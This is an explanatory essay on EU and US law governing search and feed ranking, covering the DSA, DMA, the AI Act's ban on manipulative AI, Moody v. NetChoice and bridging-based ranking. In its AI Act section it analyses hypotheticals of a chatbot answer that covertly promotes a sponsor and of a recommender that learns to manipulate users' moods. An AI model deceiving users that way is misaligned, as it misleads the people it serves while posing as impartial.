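Companies write their own risk assessments and may describe a problem for years without fixing it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission believes the risk from these advertisements stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. In July, MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) covered a separate finding on addictive design, including infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and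 personalised recommendation algorithms. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 40 lets researchers check some of this. Those vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others who meet certain conditions can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. The right is of little use if companies obstruct it, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

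The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under these rules on 31 August 2026. From January 2027, the additional duties will require OpenAI to assess the risks of its service and publish a repository of its advertisements. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. If it doesn't, an auditor who finds that ChatGPT presents facts differently to left-wing and right-wing users might have stronger rights to data about searches than about other chats.

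### Rules against favouring one's own services

EU competition law first dealt with self-promotion in search in the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for displaying its own shopping-comparison service prominently while its algorithms demoted rivals. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page of results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. The Commission had to show that Google's conduct could harm competition in the particular market, and the Court did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own service. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google denies that it still puts rivals at a disadvantage.

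The Digital Markets Act (DMA) removed much of that burden of proof. Since March 2024, its Article 6(5) has prohibited Google from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search breaks this rule. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, explains that a breach has three elements: Google offers a service distinct from search itself, other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own more favourably. The decision covers nine services, including shopping, flights and a solitaire game, and imposes a fine of €460 million.

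The hardest part is deciding where search ends and another service begins. The Commission looks at whether people can do more than find information, such as compare hotels and start a booking on the results page, and at where the information comes from. Google's box of sports results counts as a separate service because it draws mainly on licensed data instead of a search of the whole web. The decision makes no finding about AI Overviews. An Overview that only summarises web pages looks more like search, but the Commission might treat one that let people compare hotels and book a room as a separate service.

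In September Google began changing its European results. *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026) reports that services such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear before Google's own, and that Google says this will make search worse for Europeans. Google may be right, since some users may prefer its version, but *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google. An independent team could test the claim by randomly giving people the old or new page and checking how quickly they find a suitable hotel and what they pay. Industry groups welcomed the decision, but their joint statement, *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (CER, 2026), says that how compliance will work in practice is still unresolved.

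The DMA protects competitors and only partly addresses manipulation. In the earlier example of a search engine that secretly puts its own shop first, an honest label would remove the manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, but it wouldn't satisfy the DMA, which also prohibits open favouritism. A search engine could also treat every rival shop fairly and still slant its political results, and Article 6(5) wouldn't cover those results unless they involved a competing service.

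### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act directly bans certain kinds of manipulation. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a practice is prohibited only if it meets all of the ban's conditions.

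First, someone must sell, put into service or use an AI system. The system must then use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These techniques must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The people affected must also make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

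The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take a similar view and say that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training. So the retraining test described earlier for frightening crime stories could produce relevant evidence.

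The table applies the ban to a feed trained on clicks and to an AI answer that hides a sponsor.

| Condition | Feed trained on clicks | Answer with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes, since the Act's definition includes systems that generate recommendations | Yes |
| Prohibited technique | Not from predicting clicks alone, but possibly if the system has learned to change users' moods or views | Probably deceptive, because it presents advertising as impartial advice |
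| Material distortion of behaviour | Open to dispute | Likely if the answer is persuasive, since readers can't take an unknown payment into account |
| A different decision | Hard to show for one user, easier for randomly assigned groups | Likely, judging by the book experiment |
| Significant harm | Plausible for a teenager shown endless weight-loss videos, doubtful for someone mildly annoyed by politics | Doubtful for a $7 novel, plausible for a bad loan or a useless medical treatment |

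An ordinary click-trained feed therefore probably falls outside the ban because its technique isn't prohibited, while most covert advertising falls outside it because the harm is too small. The Act mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that a million people who each overpay by €5 have together suffered significant harm. But the EU's consumer law on undisclosed paid results is a simpler way to deal with a chatbot that secretly promotes a mattress.

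Lawful personalised advertising isn't banned, and under the guidelines, tailoring advertisements to people's preferences is not manipulative in itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, complying with the DSA can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act.

Article 25 of the DSA bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule applies even without AI or significant harm, so it can cover something as small as a hidden "no" button. But it excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data-protection law, and it doesn't apply to search engines as such.

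Article 25 concerns the interface, which doesn't obviously include the order of posts. Suppose an app makes the chronological feed hard to find and fills the default feed with one-sided stories. Article 25 fits the hidden setting well, but a regulator would probably challenge the one-sided feed under the rules on risk assessment.

### Ranking as protected speech in the United States

American lawmakers would find it harder to pass similar rules, because ranking can count as speech. Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't properly examined everything the laws covered. Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown* summarises the Court's view that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about how to select, order and rank other people's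 posts, because those choices are a form of expression. A state can't override them to promote what the Court called "its own vision of ideological balance". A federal court in New York had already treated search results as protected speech in a 2014 case against the Chinese search engine Baidu.

The Court left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their editorial choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply gives each user whatever it predicts they will like. FBT Gibbons' *Can States Control Your Social Media Scroll?* reads this as leaving room for states to regulate some automated curation.

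Lawyers disagree about how much regulation of feeds the First Amendment allows. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, argues that the Court signalled protection mainly for choices that enforce a platform's own content rules. Barthold, in *Barrett’s Moody Concurrence*, argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI and that Barrett's opinion is wrong. Protected and unprotected choices are difficult to separate in real feeds. X predicts what users will do, but its staff also choose the weights and decide which posts to filter out, so the same feed may contain both.

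An operator accused of political bias can usefully reply that nobody at the company chose the posts, but this weakens its claim that the ranking expresses the company's views. Illinois has used this argument against TikTok. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the state alleges that TikTok's algorithm only maximises engagement, regardless of subject matter. The state's claim survived TikTok's First Amendment challenge at an early stage, when courts assume that the alleged facts are true.

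Ordinary rules against deception still apply, so the FTC can act against disguised advertisements. A law requiring detailed explanations of editorial choices would be more vulnerable to challenge, since the Court would ask whether it burdened speech too heavily. A law requiring search engines to alternate results favoring each candidate, as Epstein and colleagues' findings might suggest, would probably face the strongest objection, because the government would be dictating their order.

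### Ranking for what people say they want

Operators can adopt a better ranking goal without waiting for a law, such as predicting what people say they want to see instead of what they click on. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by users' stated preferences, the feeds contained less angry, partisan and hostile material. But the reordering may also have reinforced echo chambers, since people tend to say they want posts from their own side.

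Another approach favours posts that people approve of across political divides, often called bridging. X uses this method for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. Its software predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

$\mu$ is the average rating, and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale that the software infers from who tends to agree with whom. This scale often resembles the political left and right. The term $i_n$ is the note's approval after adjusting for viewpoint. In X's published method, a note generally needs an $i_n$ of about 0.40 before X displays it as helpful.

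Suppose a rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "unhelpful", and that $\mu$ and $i_u$ add up to 0.3 for everyone. All the users at +1 on the scale find note A helpful, and all those at −1 find it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings if $f_n$ is 0.5 and $i_n$ is 0.2, so note A fails. Note B gets an average of 0.8 from each side, which gives it an $f_n$ of 0 and an $i_n$ of 0.5, so it passes. If nine-tenths of the raters are at +1, note A still fails even though its average rating is higher, 0.9 against 0.8, so a large group can't push a note through by outvoting the other side.

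The drawback is that people don't always agree on what is true. If note A accurately corrected a popular politician but the politician's supporters refused to accept it, the note would score just as low. A newsfeed ranked this way might also bury the complaints of a small minority that neither large group cares about. The experiments by Stray and colleagues, which included a ranking that favoured posts of interest to both parties, found only small improvements in how Americans felt about their opponents.

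The DSA doesn't require either approach. Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among the possible ways to reduce risk, but leaves the choice of ranking goal largely to the company.

### Is benevolent ranking manipulation too?

Critics can object that a feed designed to reduce hostility also steers its users, perhaps more deliberately than a feed trained on clicks, because someone has decided how users ought to feel about each other. Supporters can defend such a feed better by appealing to consent, publicity and user choice than by replying that every feed needs some order, which isn't enough to answer the objection.

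A platform could ask for consent, as the researchers who ran the re-ranking experiments did. It could, for instance, ask users whether they want to see fewer hostile political posts for the next three months. A clause in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, as the dispute over Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment showed. But even real consent covers only the reader, and someone who wrote a justified but furious post about a hospital scandal hasn't agreed to lose half of its audience.

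Publicity means being willing to announce and defend the influence, a requirement that Thaler and Sunstein adapted for nudges from the philosopher John Rawls. This rules out many practices. Facebook, for example, could hardly have announced that it was hiding friends' good news to see whether people became gloomier. An operator that re-ranks hostile posts could publish its aim and examples of posts it moved down. People would then know about the influence, though they might not be able to resist it. In the alert experiment, biased rankings still increased support for the favoured candidate when a banner alerted people to the bias.

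A switch that turns the ranking off gives people more control, and a choice between several rankings gives them even more. However, many people never change a default, so the operator's preference will still decide what most of them see. Asking everyone to choose when they join would help. Some would choose an angrier feed, and respecting their choice means accepting that. Supporters of a calmer feed can answer that hostility also affects the people it is aimed at, which is a reasonable argument for making that feed the default, but not for hiding how it works.

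These replies are more convincing when the ranking is meant to reduce abuse than when it is meant to change how users feel. Suppose a governor has taken bribes and a newspaper reports it soberly. A ranking that moves insults down would leave the report where it was, but one rewarded for making voters feel warmer towards the governor's party could score better by burying it, even if users had agreed to a friendlier feed.
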